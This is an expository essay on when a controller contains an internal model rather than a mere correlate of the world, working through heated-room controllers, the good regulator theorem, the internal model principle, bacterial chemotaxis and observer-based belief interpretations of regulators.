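# When a controller contains an internal model and not just a correlate of the world

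## Controllers, correlates and models: the terms and one example

An internal model is a part of a controlling system that reproduces, in some respect, how something outside that part behaves. It may model the arm a brain moves, the engine a governor regulates or the weather a heating system has to cope with. Control engineers, neuroscientists and philosophers of mind all use the term, though not always for the same thing. A well-known early source in psychology is Craik's *The Nature of Explanation* (1943), which proposed that an organism carries a "small-scale model" of the world and of its own possible actions, and tries out alternatives on it before acting.

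The term "model" is hard to define because a successful controller always has something inside it that varies with what it controls. A thermostat's switch is on when the room is cold and off when it is warm. The switch position is a *correlate* of the temperature, meaning an internal state that covaries with some state of the world, regardless of how, or whether, it is used. If every correlate counted as a model, finding a model inside a successful controller would not be a discovery. A model therefore has to be more than a correlate, but people disagree about what else it needs.

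### One room, three controllers

A heated room is a small enough case to work out by hand. Time goes in steps, x(k) is the temperature at step k, and u(k) is the heat that the heater adds, anywhere from 0 to 2. It is 10 degrees outside, and at each step the room loses a tenth of the difference:

x(k+1) = x(k) - 0.1(x(k) - 10) + u(k)

The target is 20 degrees. The thermometer is slow, so the reading at step k is the temperature of three steps earlier, x(k-3).

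Control theorists call the thing acted on the *plant* (here the room) and the device that sets u the *controller*. The outside temperature is a *disturbance*, an influence on the plant that the controller does not set. The process that generates the disturbance is the *exosystem*. Isidori and Marconi (2008), in *System Regulation and Design, Geometric and Algebraic Methods*, define it as a dynamical system that models all the outside inputs, commands as well as disturbances, that affect the plant. They separate it out because a designer usually knows which family of signals the disturbance belongs to, such as all the solutions of one fixed equation, but not which member it is. A designer who could measure the disturbance as it happened would have a much easier job, and one who knew nothing about it could guarantee only that the error stays within some bound. If the outside temperature w is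 constant, the equation is w(k+1) = w(k). Bin, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Internal Models in Control, Bioengineering, and Neuroscience*, give the same example of constant signals, and for a signal that oscillates at a fixed frequency they use a pair of coupled equations whose solutions are sine waves.

Here are three controllers for the room.

| Controller | Internal state | What it does at each step |
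|---|---|---|
| A | a switch, on or off | sets u = 2 if the reading is below 20, otherwise u = 0 |
| B | a running total z | adds 0.01 × (20 - reading) to z, then sets u = z |
| C | an estimate m of the present temperature | picks the u that would bring m to 20 at the next step, runs the room's equation on m with that u, and corrects the result with the late reading |

C needs some unpacking. The u that enters its copy of the room's equation is an *efference copy*: a copy of the command, sent to another part of the controlling system as well as to the heater (or, in an animal, the muscles). The part that takes the current state and a command and yields the state expected to follow is a *forward model*. C's rule for choosing u runs in the opposite direction. It takes a wanted outcome and yields the command that would bring it about, which makes it an *inverse model*; solving the room's equation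 for u gives u = 20 - m + 0.1(m - 10), cut off at 0 and 2. The correction works by comparing the late reading with C's own estimate for three steps ago and shifting m by a tenth of the gap. (The Kalman filter is a refined version of this step, which sets the size of the shift by how reliable the prediction and the reading are.)

Engineers have long used layouts like C's. Campbell, Lin and Krapp (2025) simulated one of them, the Smith predictor, in *A control engineering perspective on the advantages of efference copies*. Its controller works on an undelayed model of the plant, and the delayed sensor supplies corrections. With ordinary feedback, the average time to settle on a new target rose from 0.79 to 1.18 seconds as the sensor delay increased from zero to 100 milliseconds. With the Smith predictor, it stayed at roughly 0.84 seconds throughout.

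Writers use these terms inconsistently. By "forward model" Campbell and colleagues mean a filter that turns a *desired change* into an expected sensor response, and they warn that much of the literature on the cerebellum uses the phrase for a model of the body's dynamics. Writers use "inverse model" even more loosely. *InFoRM*, a 2026 paper on the control of movement, treats it as another name for the controller. Similarly, the philosopher Rick Grush says in *The emulation theory of representation* (2004) that any controller, including a feedback controller, implements the inverse of the plant's mapping from commands to outcomes, because the controller and the plant in series lead from a goal state to that same goal state. On that usage even A implements an inverse mapping, spread over many steps of switching on and off, although no part of A computes one. Whether a device implements a mapping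 is therefore a separate question from whether some part of it is a model.

All three controllers use *feedback*, which FBSwiki's *Introduction*, a chapter summary from a control textbook, defines as a connection between dynamical systems in which each influences the other. Under *feedforward* control, the command does not depend on the plant's state. For example, a builder could calculate the room's heat loss in advance and fix the heater at u = 1. Feedforward is fast because it doesn't wait for an error to appear, but it can't correct for anything unexpected. Another textbook chapter, *Historical Introduction*, calls compensation for unknown disturbances and unknown dynamics the major reason to use feedback.

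### What each controller does

With controller A, when the room warms past 20 degrees, the reading is still below 20, so the heater stays on three steps too long. When the room cools past 20, the heater comes on three steps late. The temperature therefore swings between about 17 and 23 degrees, with one full cycle every twelve steps. The switch is correlated with the room because it shows whether the temperature was above or below 20 three steps ago.

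B does better in the long run. Its total, z, stops changing only when the error is zero, which means the room is at 20. The room stays at 20 only if the heater replaces exactly the heat that leaks out, which is 0.1 × (20 - 10) = 1, so z settles at 1. If the outside temperature then falls to 5, the leak at 20 degrees becomes 0.1 × (20 - 5) = 1.5. The room cools to just under 17, and the accumulated errors push z up to about 1.65. After some shrinking oscillations, the room returns to 20 and z settles at 1.5. Engineers call this integral action. According to FBSwiki, it is used because a correction that is only proportional to the error does not by itself force the error to zero. Once the system has settled, z tracks the heat loss, and through it the weather, which B has no instrument to measure. It doesn't track the room temperature, which settles at 20 in both mild and cold weather.

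C warms a room from 10 degrees to 20 in seven steps and holds it there without overshooting, because m does not lag behind the room's temperature. The correlate is more obvious in C than in the other two controllers, since m equals the current temperature. But C's equation fixes the outside temperature at 10. If the outside temperature falls to 5, the late readings correct m only partly, and the room settles near 17 while m stays just under 20. B still ends up on target after a change in the weather.

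Next, suppose someone unplugs the thermometer and turns the target down to 16 while the room is at 20 and the outside at 10, and that a missing reading counts as no reading, not as zero degrees. A has nothing to compare with the target, so its switch stays as it was and the room drifts towards 30 if the heater was on, or towards 10 if it was off. B has no error to add, so its total stays at 1 and the room stays at 20. In C the estimate m keeps changing: 20, 19, 18.1, 17.3, 16.6, 16. The heater stays off for four steps, comes on faintly for one, and then holds at 0.6. The real room goes through the same temperatures because the equation happens to be right. If the outside then fell to 5, m would stay at 16 while the room sank towards 11.

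### Why correlation is cheap

We should expect a working controller to contain correlates. The plant affects the controller through the sensor, and the controller affects the plant through the heater, so the two will covary. Many things that have nothing to do with control will covary with them too. In cold weather, for example, the heater's casing gets warmer and the electricity meter runs faster, but the casing's temperature matters little to any theory of internal models.

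A's switching is also a correlate of the outdoor temperature, even though A's rule doesn't include that temperature. The heater is on for six out of every twelve steps when it is 10 outside, and for nine out of every thirteen when it is 5. An observer who recorded the switching could therefore estimate the outdoor temperature, although no part of A stores the proportion of steps the heater is on.

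Even the fixed numbers in a controller carry information about the plant. If B's 0.01 were replaced with 0.05, the room's swings would grow instead of dying out, so whoever chose 0.01 had some grasp of how fast the room responds and how late the thermometer is. *Historical Introduction* claims that all controller design implies a model of the system, spelled out or not. That seems right, but the model may be in the designer's head or on paper, so it does not follow that the controller itself contains one.

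It is also not always obvious which parts belong to the controller. In a modern controller, wires connect separate components, and the boundary is easy to see. In James Watt's steam engine, as the same chapter points out, nothing in particular distinguishes the parts of the governor from the parts of the engine. Bin and colleagues see the same difficulty in biology, where a cell or an organism regulates itself and is hard to divide into plant and controller. Any claim that a model is *inside* the controller therefore depends on where someone has drawn the boundary.

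### Shared structure

For Craik, a model had to do more than covary with the process it imitates. It had to be a physical or chemical system with a "similar relation-structure" to that process, working in the same way "in the aspects under consideration at any moment". His favourite example was Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys and levers that looks nothing like the sea. It combines oscillations of several frequencies into one that rises and falls as the water does at a given place. Craik hypothesised that thought works in the same three stages as such a machine. Outside events become internal patterns, the patterns interact to produce further patterns, and these lead back to events, as when an engineer builds a bridge to the design chosen by calculation. The engineer can thus discover that a design would fail before building it, which costs less than building a bridge that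 collapses.

A *homomorphism* is a precise mathematical notion close to "similar relation-structure". It is a mapping from one system to another that preserves chosen relations, or the way states follow one another. Suppose one system moves from state s to state f(s) and another from t to g(t). A mapping h from the first to the second is a homomorphism if h(f(s)) = g(h(s)) for every s. This means that letting the first system take a step and then applying h gives the same state as applying h and then letting the second system take a step.

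A day can be divided into four states that follow each other in a ring: night, morning, afternoon and evening, then night again. A device flips between 0 and 1 each time the day moves to its next state. If we map night and afternoon to 0, and morning and evening to 1, the device always matches the day's label. It is a coarse copy, since it does not separate night from afternoon, but it is consistent. We can also sort the day into dark (evening and night) and light (morning and afternoon). This sorting is not a homomorphism onto any two-state device, because dark sometimes leads to dark and sometimes to light, so the current label does not determine the next. A light sensor would be perfectly correlated with this sorting, so a state can be an excellent correlate of an object without copying how the object moves from state to state.

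Much of the theory of regulation relies on this notion. In 1970 the cyberneticians Roger Conant and Ross Ashby claimed that every good regulator must be a model of its system. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, explain that by "model" Conant and Ashby meant the target of a homomorphism, which behaves like a coarse-grained version of the thing modelled. Wonham (2018), in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, derives a stricter mapping for his class of controllers. It never merges two states of the exosystem, so it copies the exosystem in full.

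Any system has a homomorphism onto a system with a single state, because the condition holds trivially when every state maps to that one. By this test, even a stone would count as a model of the weather. Richer matches are harder to find, but they also occur where nobody would expect a model. Craik wrote that nature has many processes that parallel one another, and his examples include the emptying of a pool and the discharge of a cat's electrified fur. He thought that inorganic nature mostly lacks the *use* of such parallels, which would require sense organs and something like a nervous system to connect them. His proposal thus requires both a similar structure and a use for that similarity, but he never specified how much of each a model needs.

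Engineers and philosophers have since given five main answers to the question of what makes something a model. The first, from Conant and Ashby and from the internal model principle, is that a model is whatever in the controller reproduces the dynamics of what it must regulate or cancel. On this account, successful regulation guarantees, under stated conditions, that the controller has a model. Virgo and colleagues hold that a controller has a model when an observer can consistently interpret its states as beliefs about its surroundings, updated as readings come in, so the model belongs partly to the interpretation. For Grush, a model is a part that turns inputs into outputs as the body or the world does, and can stand in for it even when disconnected from it. Defenders of structural representation say that a model is a set of internal states whose relations match relations in the world,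 where the system gets its task done because of the match. Some philosophers deny that models differ in kind from detectors, which are states that some condition reliably triggers and that set off a response.

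## The view that successful regulation requires a model of what is regulated

Engineers often begin designing a regulator by building a model of the system it will regulate, and for a long time they saw this step as optional. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, set out to prove that it is necessary. They also concluded that the brain, to regulate its owner's survival well, must learn by forming models of its environment, so neurophysiologists would know in advance what to look for. They proved something much weaker. A later repair of their theorem and the internal model principle, a separate result from control engineering, give the view better support, though each holds only under its own conditions.

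### The good regulator theorem

The theorem concerns three variables: S is the state of the system, R is the action of the regulator, and Z is the outcome, which depends on both. In one of Conant and Ashby's examples, a hunter shoots at a passing pheasant. S covers the movements of the bird and the gun, R is what happens in the hunter's brain, and Z is a hit or a miss. Each value of S has a fixed probability, and a regulator is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state.

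Conant and Ashby measure success by the entropy of the outcome, H(Z) = -Σ p(z) log p(z). It is zero if the outcome is always the same and grows as the probabilities spread more evenly over more outcomes. Entropy also works for outcomes that have no numerical scale, such as the species of fish in a trawler's net. By this measure, a regulator is best if it makes H(Z) as small as possible.

Suppose the weather outside a room is mild, cold or freezing, with equal probability, and the heater has three settings:

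| Heater | Mild | Cold | Freezing |
|---|---|---|---|
| low | right | cool | cool |
| medium | hot | right | cool |
| high | hot | right | right |

A regulator might choose medium in cold weather and high in freezing weather, but toss a coin between low and medium when it is mild. The room would then be right five times in six and hot one time in six, which gives an entropy of 0.65 bits. "Right" is already the likelier outcome, so moving probability to it from "hot" makes the distribution more lopsided, which always lowers the entropy. If the regulator always chose low in mild weather, the entropy would fall to zero. Any regulator that sometimes produces one outcome and sometimes another in the same state can be improved in this way. Therefore, in each state, all the actions an optimal regulator might take lead to a single outcome.

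This lemma makes up most of the proof. An optimal regulator could still choose randomly between medium and high in cold weather, since both settings give the right temperature. Conant and Ashby regard such randomness as needless complexity. Choosing one action for each state removes it and leaves a mapping h from states to actions, such as mild to low, cold to medium and freezing to high. They call the regulator a "model" only in the sense that its action is a function of the system's state.

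The title of Conant and Ashby's paper claims more than their theorem proves. The theorem covers only the simplest optimal regulators. Conant and Ashby admit that others may do just as well without being models, and Virgo and colleagues repeat the point. The coin-tossing heater is one such regulator.

The mapping h can also carry no information about the system being regulated. In a cellar that the weather never affects, a heater left on one setting produces the same outcome every day. The heater is a simplest optimal regulator, but h sends every state of the weather to the same action. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024) raises this case and concludes that the theorem is better understood as a result about random variables and entropy than about models.

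The function h also doesn't have to preserve the transitions between states. The light sensor that sorts the day into dark and light satisfies the definition because its reading is a function of the time of day, even though that sorting is not a homomorphism. Conant and Ashby discuss homomorphisms between machines at some length before stating the theorem, but they prove only that h is a function from one set of events to another.

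John Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, called Conant and Ashby's title and summary perhaps "the most misleading title and summary I have ever seen" on a mathematical paper. One of Wentworth's complaints is that the proof assumes the regulator receives the exact state S. A device that merely passes on its input would then count as a model of a system of any complexity.

Low entropy is also an odd standard of success. In the discussion under Wentworth's post, one reader imagined a city whose streets tend to fill with rubbish. A regulator that did nothing would score better than one that tried to clear the rubbish and sometimes failed, because the streets would be filthy every time and the outcome would not vary. Another participant showed how to turn maximising utility into minimising entropy by choosing a suitable outcome variable, but conceded that the 1970 proof does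 not work with that construction.

### A regulator with later goals to serve

Wentworth's repair starts by giving the regulator only some data X about the state and changing its goal from low entropy to high expected utility. Each value of X gives a probability distribution over the possible states, called the *posterior*. If two values give the same posterior, the same action is best for both, so the simplest optimal regulator acts on the posterior alone. It therefore behaves like a device that computes the posterior and then discards X. But a table that lists the regulator's action for each value of X would behave the same way without computing a posterior.

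Wentworth adds a second stage to get a model inside the regulator. Suppose a controller reads a barometer in the evening, stores a note M and loses access to the reading. In the morning a second input, Y, sets the task, and the controller must choose an action using only M and Y. The task might be deciding whether to leave a skylight open above a carpet, which is worthwhile only if the chance of rain is below 40 per cent, or it might be one with a different threshold. For the skylight task, M must differ between an evening reading that implies a 30 per cent chance of rain and one that implies 50 per cent.

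Suppose that for any two different posteriors, there is a possible task on which the best actions differ. A controller whose notes merged two posteriors would sometimes choose wrongly, so an optimal controller must have different notes for different posteriors. Suppose also that the controller stores no more than it needs. Then it must have the same notes whenever the posterior is the same. The notes therefore match the posteriors one to one, and this is the sense in which M is a model.

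This is an advance on the 1970 result because it concerns what the controller stores and not just how it behaves. It requires a controller that makes optimal decisions, stores nothing superfluous and faces a rich enough set of later tasks. Virgo and colleagues point to later work with a similar aim, which extracts world models from agents trained on many tasks. Wentworth's conclusion is also weaker than it may sound. A one-to-one match allows any code, so the notes for 30 and 31 per cent need not resemble each other. The posterior is about the state S, so unless S includes the system's future, M need not contain anything about how one state leads to the next.

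### The internal model principle on one heated room

Control engineers proved a result about dynamics by requiring more than optimal behaviour. Francis and Wonham (1976) studied linear systems in which the error decays to zero for every disturbance in a given class, even if the plant differs somewhat from the designer's description of it. They proved that the controller must use feedback of the error and must contain "a suitably reduplicated model of the dynamic structure of the exogenous signals" (quoted by Bin and colleagues). The exosystem generates these signals.

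Controller B, the one with the running total, shows why. We can ignore the delay in the thermometer and the limits of the heater, and begin with a cruder controller that sets u = 0.9e, where e = 20 - x is the error. When it is 10 degrees outside, the room comes to rest where the heat supplied equals the heat lost:

0.9(20 - x) = 0.1(x - 10)

The solution is x = 19. The remaining one-degree error cannot go away, because with no error the heater would be off. Raising the gain above 0.9 reduces the error, but at 1.9 or more, each correction overshoots the resting point by at least as much as the room was away from it, so the temperature never settles. Just below that gain, the error is still half a degree. The designer could instead add a constant, u = 1 + 0.9e, which removes the error when it is 10 degrees outside but leaves half a degree when it is 5.

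Any controller whose only input is the error receives zero at every step once it holds the room at exactly 20. To keep the room there, it must give the command 0.1(20 - w), where w is the outside temperature. This is 1 when w is 10 and 1.5 when w is 5. The controller must therefore be able to give either command indefinitely on the same input of zero, and only its internal state can determine which one it gives. It must have a different state for each outside temperature, and each of those states must persist.

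B's running total meets this requirement. When the error is zero, its rule reduces to z(k+1) = z(k), which has the same form as the exosystem's equation, w(k+1) = w(k). Either equation can produce any constant. The errors that occur while the room is away from 20 determine the constant z settles at.

Suppose next that the outside temperature rises and falls between 5 and 15 degrees in a smooth cycle of 24 steps. To stay at 20, the room needs heat that swings between 0.5 and 1.5 in the same rhythm. B cannot supply it with zero error, since z would then stay where it was. Under B the room swings by about 2.2 degrees on either side of 20. With the heater fixed at 1 it would swing by only 1.9, so here the running total makes things slightly worse. What the controller needs is a pair of numbers that keep turning into each other:

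p(k+1) = p(k) cos θ + q(k) sin θ

q(k+1) = q(k) cos θ - p(k) sin θ

Here θ is 15 degrees, one twenty-fourth of a full turn. Without any input, p rises and falls once every 24 steps, with a size and timing that depend on where the pair started. If the controller adds p to z, and the error feeds into all three numbers with suitable gains, the error decays to zero. An oscillator with a period of 20 steps would not work, because without input it could produce only a 20-step cycle.

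The controller has to generate the *command* that keeps the error at zero. In a linear plant, this command has the same frequencies as the disturbance, so a copy of the exosystem is enough. If the heater's output were the square of the command, the command would have to follow the square root of the wave. That curve also contains faster oscillations, so a single oscillator would leave some error. Bin and colleagues describe how engineers met this problem when they extended the principle to nonlinear plants, where the internal model has to reproduce a signal that depends on both the plant and the exosystem.

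### What feedback and robustness contribute

A controller can hold the room at 20 without any of this if it measures the outdoor temperature w and sets u = 0.1(20 - w). The room's equation becomes x(k+1) = 0.9x(k) + 2, so the room temperature converges to 20 whatever the weather does. This controller has no memory, so it cannot contain a copy of anything's dynamics. Perfect regulation on its own therefore does not require an internal model in the engineers' sense.

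The outdoor thermometer works only if the designer's numbers are right. If the room loses 0.12 of the temperature difference at each step instead of 0.1, the room settles at about 18.3 degrees when it is 10 degrees outside. B still brings the room to 20 degrees, with z settling at 1.2.

Wonham separates two claims. The first is that perfect regulation together with error feedback implies an internal model. Error feedback means that nothing outside the controller influences its state while the error is zero, a condition that the outdoor thermometer violates. The second is that *robust* perfect regulation, which survives changes in the system, implies both error feedback and an internal model. The second claim assumes that the possible changes are rich. If the plant and the exosystem can vary through all their states while the controller makes the same transition, the controller's next state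 cannot depend on them.

Conant and Ashby ranked the two designs in the opposite order. They preferred regulation that responds to the cause of an error, and considered regulation by error primitive and inferior because the error has to occur before the regulator can respond. A cow's nervous system, for example, senses cold air at the skin and raises heat production before the blood has cooled. Both rankings have merit. Under B, the room temperature dips whenever the weather changes and then recovers fully. Using the outdoor thermometer prevents the dip, but any mistake about the leak causes a permanent error in the room temperature.

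### The abstract version and its assumptions

*A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) restates the principle without relying on linear equations, for any systems that consist of states and rules for updating them. For systems without inputs, it defines a model as a surjective homomorphism from one system to another. This is a map between their states for which updating a state and then mapping it gives the same result as mapping it and then updating. *Surjective* means that every state of the second system is the image of some state of the first.

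Their version assumes an exosystem that runs by itself, a plant, and a controller that interacts with the plant. The whole system must eventually enter a set of target states and stay there, whatever state it starts in. After that, the controller must run without input. The settled controller is then a model of the whole settled system, including the controller itself. The proof is short, because the map that keeps only the controller's state is already of the required kind, provided that the controller's next state depends only on its current state.

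The familiar conclusion that the controller models the exosystem requires one more assumption, which is that each state of the exosystem corresponds to exactly one state of the whole system once it has settled. Baltieri and colleagues find this assumption hard to motivate. It holds for B, where an outside temperature of 10 goes only with x = 20 and z = 1. It fails if two heaters share the room and each has its own running total. When it is 10 degrees outside, any two totals that add up to 1 will keep the room at 20, so the heaters regulate the room perfectly even though the outside temperature does not determine the controller's state.

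They also say that requiring the controller to run without input is a strong condition. If the target is a band, say from 19 to 21 degrees, and there is noise, a controller has to keep responding to readings to stay inside the band. The theorem does not cover such controllers, which include many ordinary devices that work well enough.

The definition also admits what Baltieri and colleagues call a *trivial model*. Put a clock inside the heater's case, with no connection to the heater. The whole now consists of two parts that never interact. Ignoring all but the clock is a surjective map that commutes with the dynamics, so the clock models the whole, although its hands tell us nothing about the room. Even in better cases, the map belongs to the designer's or theorist's description of the two systems and need not correspond to any mechanism. (Baltieri and colleagues go on to show that such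 models can also be read as Bayesian beliefs, of an unusual sort that no observation alters.)

### Integral feedback in bacteria

Engineers use the principle to build controllers, while biologists use it to look for internal models in systems that already regulate perfectly. Their standard case is chemotaxis in the bacterium *Escherichia coli*, its movement towards food and away from toxins. A signalling pathway that starts at the cell's receptors controls how it swims. When the concentration of a nutrient jumps to a new constant level, the pathway's activity changes and then returns to its original level, a response known as *perfect adaptation*. *Autonomous and Assisted Control for Synthetic Microbiology* explains that the receptors become less sensitive, so the cell can detect further changes across a wide range of concentrations.

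Yi and colleagues showed that this return to baseline results from an integral feedback loop, that is, a running total like B's. *A biomolecular proportional integral controller based on feedback regulations of protein level* describes how the amount of a molecule can serve as this total. The output of the pathway speeds up the molecule's production, while the molecule breaks down at a rate that does not depend on how much of it there is. Its amount then rises or falls at a rate that depends on how far the output is from a fixed level, and stays constant only when the output is at that level.

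A cell is hard to divide into plant and controller, so Bin and colleagues present a version by their co-author Eduardo Sontag that requires neither that division nor the robustness condition. It instead requires the output to respond to sudden changes in the input, because a system that ignored its input would "adapt" without any internal model. It also requires some technical conditions on the equations, and it covers constant and oscillating inputs but not inputs that grow without limit.

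Their example is a circuit that is common in cells. A stimulus u promotes the formation of a substance y, and also that of a substance x, which holds y back. With all the constants set to 1, the equations are:

rate of change of x = u - x

rate of change of y = u/x - y

If u doubles, y rises sharply. Then x doubles as well, and y falls back to 1. Nothing in these equations feeds y back into x, so the circuit does not look like a feedback controller. But the quantity y - log x changes at the rate 1 - y, because the terms in u cancel. It therefore adds up the difference between y and its resting level, just as z adds up the errors in the room. The circuit does contain an integrator, as the theorem implies, but finding it takes a change of variables, and no single substance carries the total. The integrator is easier to identify in a design by Briat and colleagues, which bioengineers have since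 built into *E. coli*. In that design, two molecules destroy each other in pairs, and the difference between their amounts is the running total.

For a swimming bacterium, the principle covers only part of the task. Dufour, Fu and colleagues (2014), in *Limits of Feedback Control in Bacterial Chemotaxis*, point out that integral feedback guarantees a return to rest when the input stays constant, but a navigating cell keeps changing its own input, so its receptors may operate far from their resting state. The exosystem of the theorems takes no input from the controller, so it poorly describes the surroundings of anything that moves through them. *E. coli* is also a simple case. Hamadeh, Roberts and colleagues (2011), in *Feedback Control Architecture and the Bacterial Chemotaxis Network*, report that most bacteria have several counterparts of its chemotaxis proteins and correspondingly more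 complex pathways.

### The algorithmic regulator

A recent theorem gives up exact regulation and the division into plant and exosystem altogether. Ruffini (2025), in *The Algorithmic Regulator*, works with *Kolmogorov complexity*: K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x. A long string of zeros has a low complexity, and a typical random string has a complexity close to its own length. Ruffini treats the world W and the regulator R as two programs that exchange signals for a fixed number of steps, and compares the world's output with the regulator on and with it off. A good regulator makes the output simpler. The size of the improvement is

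Δ = K(output with R off) - K(output with R on)

The information that the two programs share is

M(W:R) = K(W) + K(R) - K(W,R)

M(W:R) is the number of bits we save by describing W and R together instead of separately. Ruffini counts R as containing a model of W if M(W:R) is positive, up to a small correction, so that knowing R shortens the description of W.

The theorem assigns each program a prior probability that halves with every extra bit of length. It then bounds the probability of a given pair of W and R, given the regulated output and the complexity of the unregulated output. This probability is at most a constant times 2^(M(W:R) - Δ), so the bound halves for each bit by which the shared information falls short of Δ. If a regulator makes a large difference, pairs that share little information are therefore unlikely to have produced the observed output. No algorithm can compute K exactly,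 so Ruffini suggests estimating Δ with ordinary compression software.

This is a statement about which explanations to favour, and particular regulators can be exceptions. One example is a regulator that consists only of the instruction to switch off a radio playing a long, unpredictable broadcast. Δ is huge because silence replaces the broadcast, but the information shared between the regulator and the radio cannot be much larger than the regulator's own program, which is tiny. Someone who can inspect the radio and the switch does not need the prior, and will find hardly any model there. Ruffini grants that a simple output alone does not prove that W and R share much information.

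Ruffini's definition is also broad. An on/off thermostat has no integrator and so no internal model of constant disturbances, but Ruffini holds that it still has a compressed model of the room, because its rule reflects that heating raises the temperature and that rooms respond slowly. The designer used knowledge of the room to set B's 0.01, and by this definition that knowledge is also part of a model inside B.

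### The verdict on A, B and C

By the internal model principle, B is the only one of the three controllers with a model of the weather. Nothing in A could keep producing a different constant for each outside temperature. A also never regulates the room exactly, so the theorem does not apply to it.

C has a copy of the room's equation, the most obvious model in any of the three controllers, but this copy is not the internal model that the principle requires. Bin and colleagues place forward models outside the principle because copies of the command drive them. C lacks a state that can take on the value of any constant outside temperature and keep it, so the room settles near 17 degrees when it is 5 outside. We can repair C by adding a second estimate, of the outside temperature, which stays the same from step to step except when the late readings correct it. This gives C an integrator, and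 with suitable gains C then reaches 20 degrees in any constant weather.

The view needs a qualification. Conant and Ashby referred to a model of the system that is *regulated*, but the internal model principle guarantees a model of whatever *disturbs* that system, and B regulates the room without containing a copy of it. The two definitions can also give opposite results for the same device. The controller with the outdoor thermometer is a model of the weather by the 1970 definition, because its action is a function of the weather, but it contains no model by the internal model principle.

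The main objection is that an integrator is barely a model. It is one number that stays the same until an error changes it, and it would work equally well in a ship's autopilot holding course against a steady current. It does not even represent the weather unambiguously, because z settles at 1.2 both when it is 8 degrees outside and when it is 10 degrees outside and the walls leak a fifth more heat than they should. If this is a model, the word has lost most of what Craik meant by it, since nobody could use z to try out an action before taking it.

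Defenders can answer that the model is simple because the world it copies is simple. A constant disturbance never changes. A daily cycle requires an oscillator, and a disturbance with several rhythms requires one for each. A controller that kept a floating dock perfectly level against the tides, with the error as its only input, would have to contain something much like Kelvin's tide predictor. Such a model also remains useful without input from the world. B kept the room at 20 with its thermometer unplugged, and a controller with the right oscillator would likewise keep following the daily cycle.

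I find this reply convincing for disturbances with a complex structure, but less so for constant ones. Almost anything that stays constant has the right dynamics to model a constant disturbance, so only its place in the feedback loop distinguishes the internal model from other constant things.

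## The view that a model is an observer's interpretation of the controller

Researchers in artificial life have built many robots that do their jobs with no apparent internal model, which seems to contradict the claim that every good regulator has one. Virgo and colleagues defend the claim by defining a model differently. On their definition, a controller has a model if an observer can assign beliefs to its internal states, and those beliefs change over time as a careful reasoner's would. They prove that an observer can do this for every controller that regulates successfully, even if it isn't optimal or never runs without input. The model therefore depends partly on the observer, who assigns the beliefs.

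### The theorem in a room with four temperatures

The theorem concerns two machines that exchange signals in discrete steps. The agent has a set of internal states X, a rule r that gives its action in each state, and a rule u that gives its next state from its present state and a sensor reading. The environment has a set of states Y and a rule e that gives its next state and the sensor reading from its present state and the agent's action. None of these rules involves chance. Together the machines form one system that runs by itself, and each of its states is a pair (x, y).

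Suppose a room can have only the temperatures 1, 2, 3 and 4. At each step it warms by one if the heater is on and cools by one if the heater is off, except that it cannot go above 4 or below 1. A sensor then reports whether the new temperature is at least 3. If it is, the heater is off for the next step. Otherwise, it is on.

The observer decides what counts as success by choosing a *good set* of pairs. If the goal is a temperature of 2 or 3, four pairs are good, since the heater may be on or off at either temperature. Two of them lead out of the good set, (on, 3) to a temperature of 4 and (off, 2) to 1. From (on, 2), the room warms to 3 and the heater switches off, and from (off, 3), the room cools to 2 and the heater switches on. These last two pairs alternate forever, so they form a *regulating set*, a non-empty subset of the good set that is closed under the dynamics, meaning that a system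 that starts in it never leaves. An agent is a good regulator if at least one such set exists.

The *belief map* ψ comes straight from the regulating set R. It assigns to each state of the agent all the states of the environment that occur with it in R:

ψ(x) = all y for which (x, y) is in R

In the room, "on" occurs only when the temperature is 2 and "off" only when it is 3. The observer therefore reads "on" as the belief that the temperature is 2 and "off" as the belief that it is 3.

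These beliefs also have to change in a sensible way. Imagine a person who knows that the environment is in one of the states in a set B, takes action a and receives reading s. That person can work out what the new state might be:

update(B, a, s) = all y' for which e(y, a) = (y', s) for some y in B

Virgo and colleagues also let the person forget things, and so end up with a larger set than this. A belief map is *consistent* if the belief assigned to the agent's next state always includes everything in the update:

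update(ψ(x), r(x), s) ⊆ ψ(u(x, s))

Someone who believes that the temperature is 2 and knows that the heater is on should expect the temperature to be 3 next and the sensor to report "at least 3". After that report the heater switches off, and "off" stands for 3, as the condition requires. A report of "below 3" would contradict the belief, so no possible states would remain after the update. The condition would then hold automatically, because every set includes the empty set.

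R is closed under the dynamics exactly when ψ is consistent. It is non-empty exactly when at least one state of the agent carries a non-empty belief, and it lies inside the good set exactly when every belief, if true, guarantees that the goal is met. This proves the theorem that an agent is a good regulator if and only if an observer can interpret it as having beliefs about its environment, updating them consistently, and acting in a way that it always believes will meet its goal.

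The good set may also concern the agent's own states, such as an animal's body temperature. The beliefs are still about the animal's surroundings, so an organism that regulates only itself also has a model of its environment.

The proof is short because the belief map is just the regulating set R, sorted by the agent's states, so anyone who knows R already knows the beliefs. The definition of a good regulator also doesn't single out the heater as the agent. An observer could equally treat the room as the agent and interpret a temperature of 2 as its belief that the heater is on. Virgo and colleagues accept this and say that the observer chooses which machine to treat as the agent.

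### Doorstops, timers and robots

Virgo and colleagues give a doorstop as an example of an empty model. It has a single state, so it always believes that the door is somewhere in the regulating set and will still be there at the next step. A heater fixed at u = 1 in the room from the first section is similar. When it is 10 degrees outside, a room that starts between 19 and 21 degrees stays in that range, so the heater always "believes" that the room is in that range. Virgo and colleagues call such an interpretation trivial because the belief does not depend on the agent's state, and they see little reason to take it seriously.

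Virgo and colleagues put a detective at the other extreme, who questions witnesses and eliminates suspects until one is left. The detective's beliefs depend on what has happened so far, and the investigation would fail if they didn't. The robots that seem to manage without models lie in between. A small vehicle that steers towards a lamp through wires from its light sensors to its wheels has no internal state except the latest reading, so the beliefs an observer can assign to it depend on that one reading. It has a model by the theorem, but a very limited one. Unlike Conant and Ashby, Virgo and colleagues do not conclude that a designer must start from a model, because a person can make a doorstop without modelling the door.

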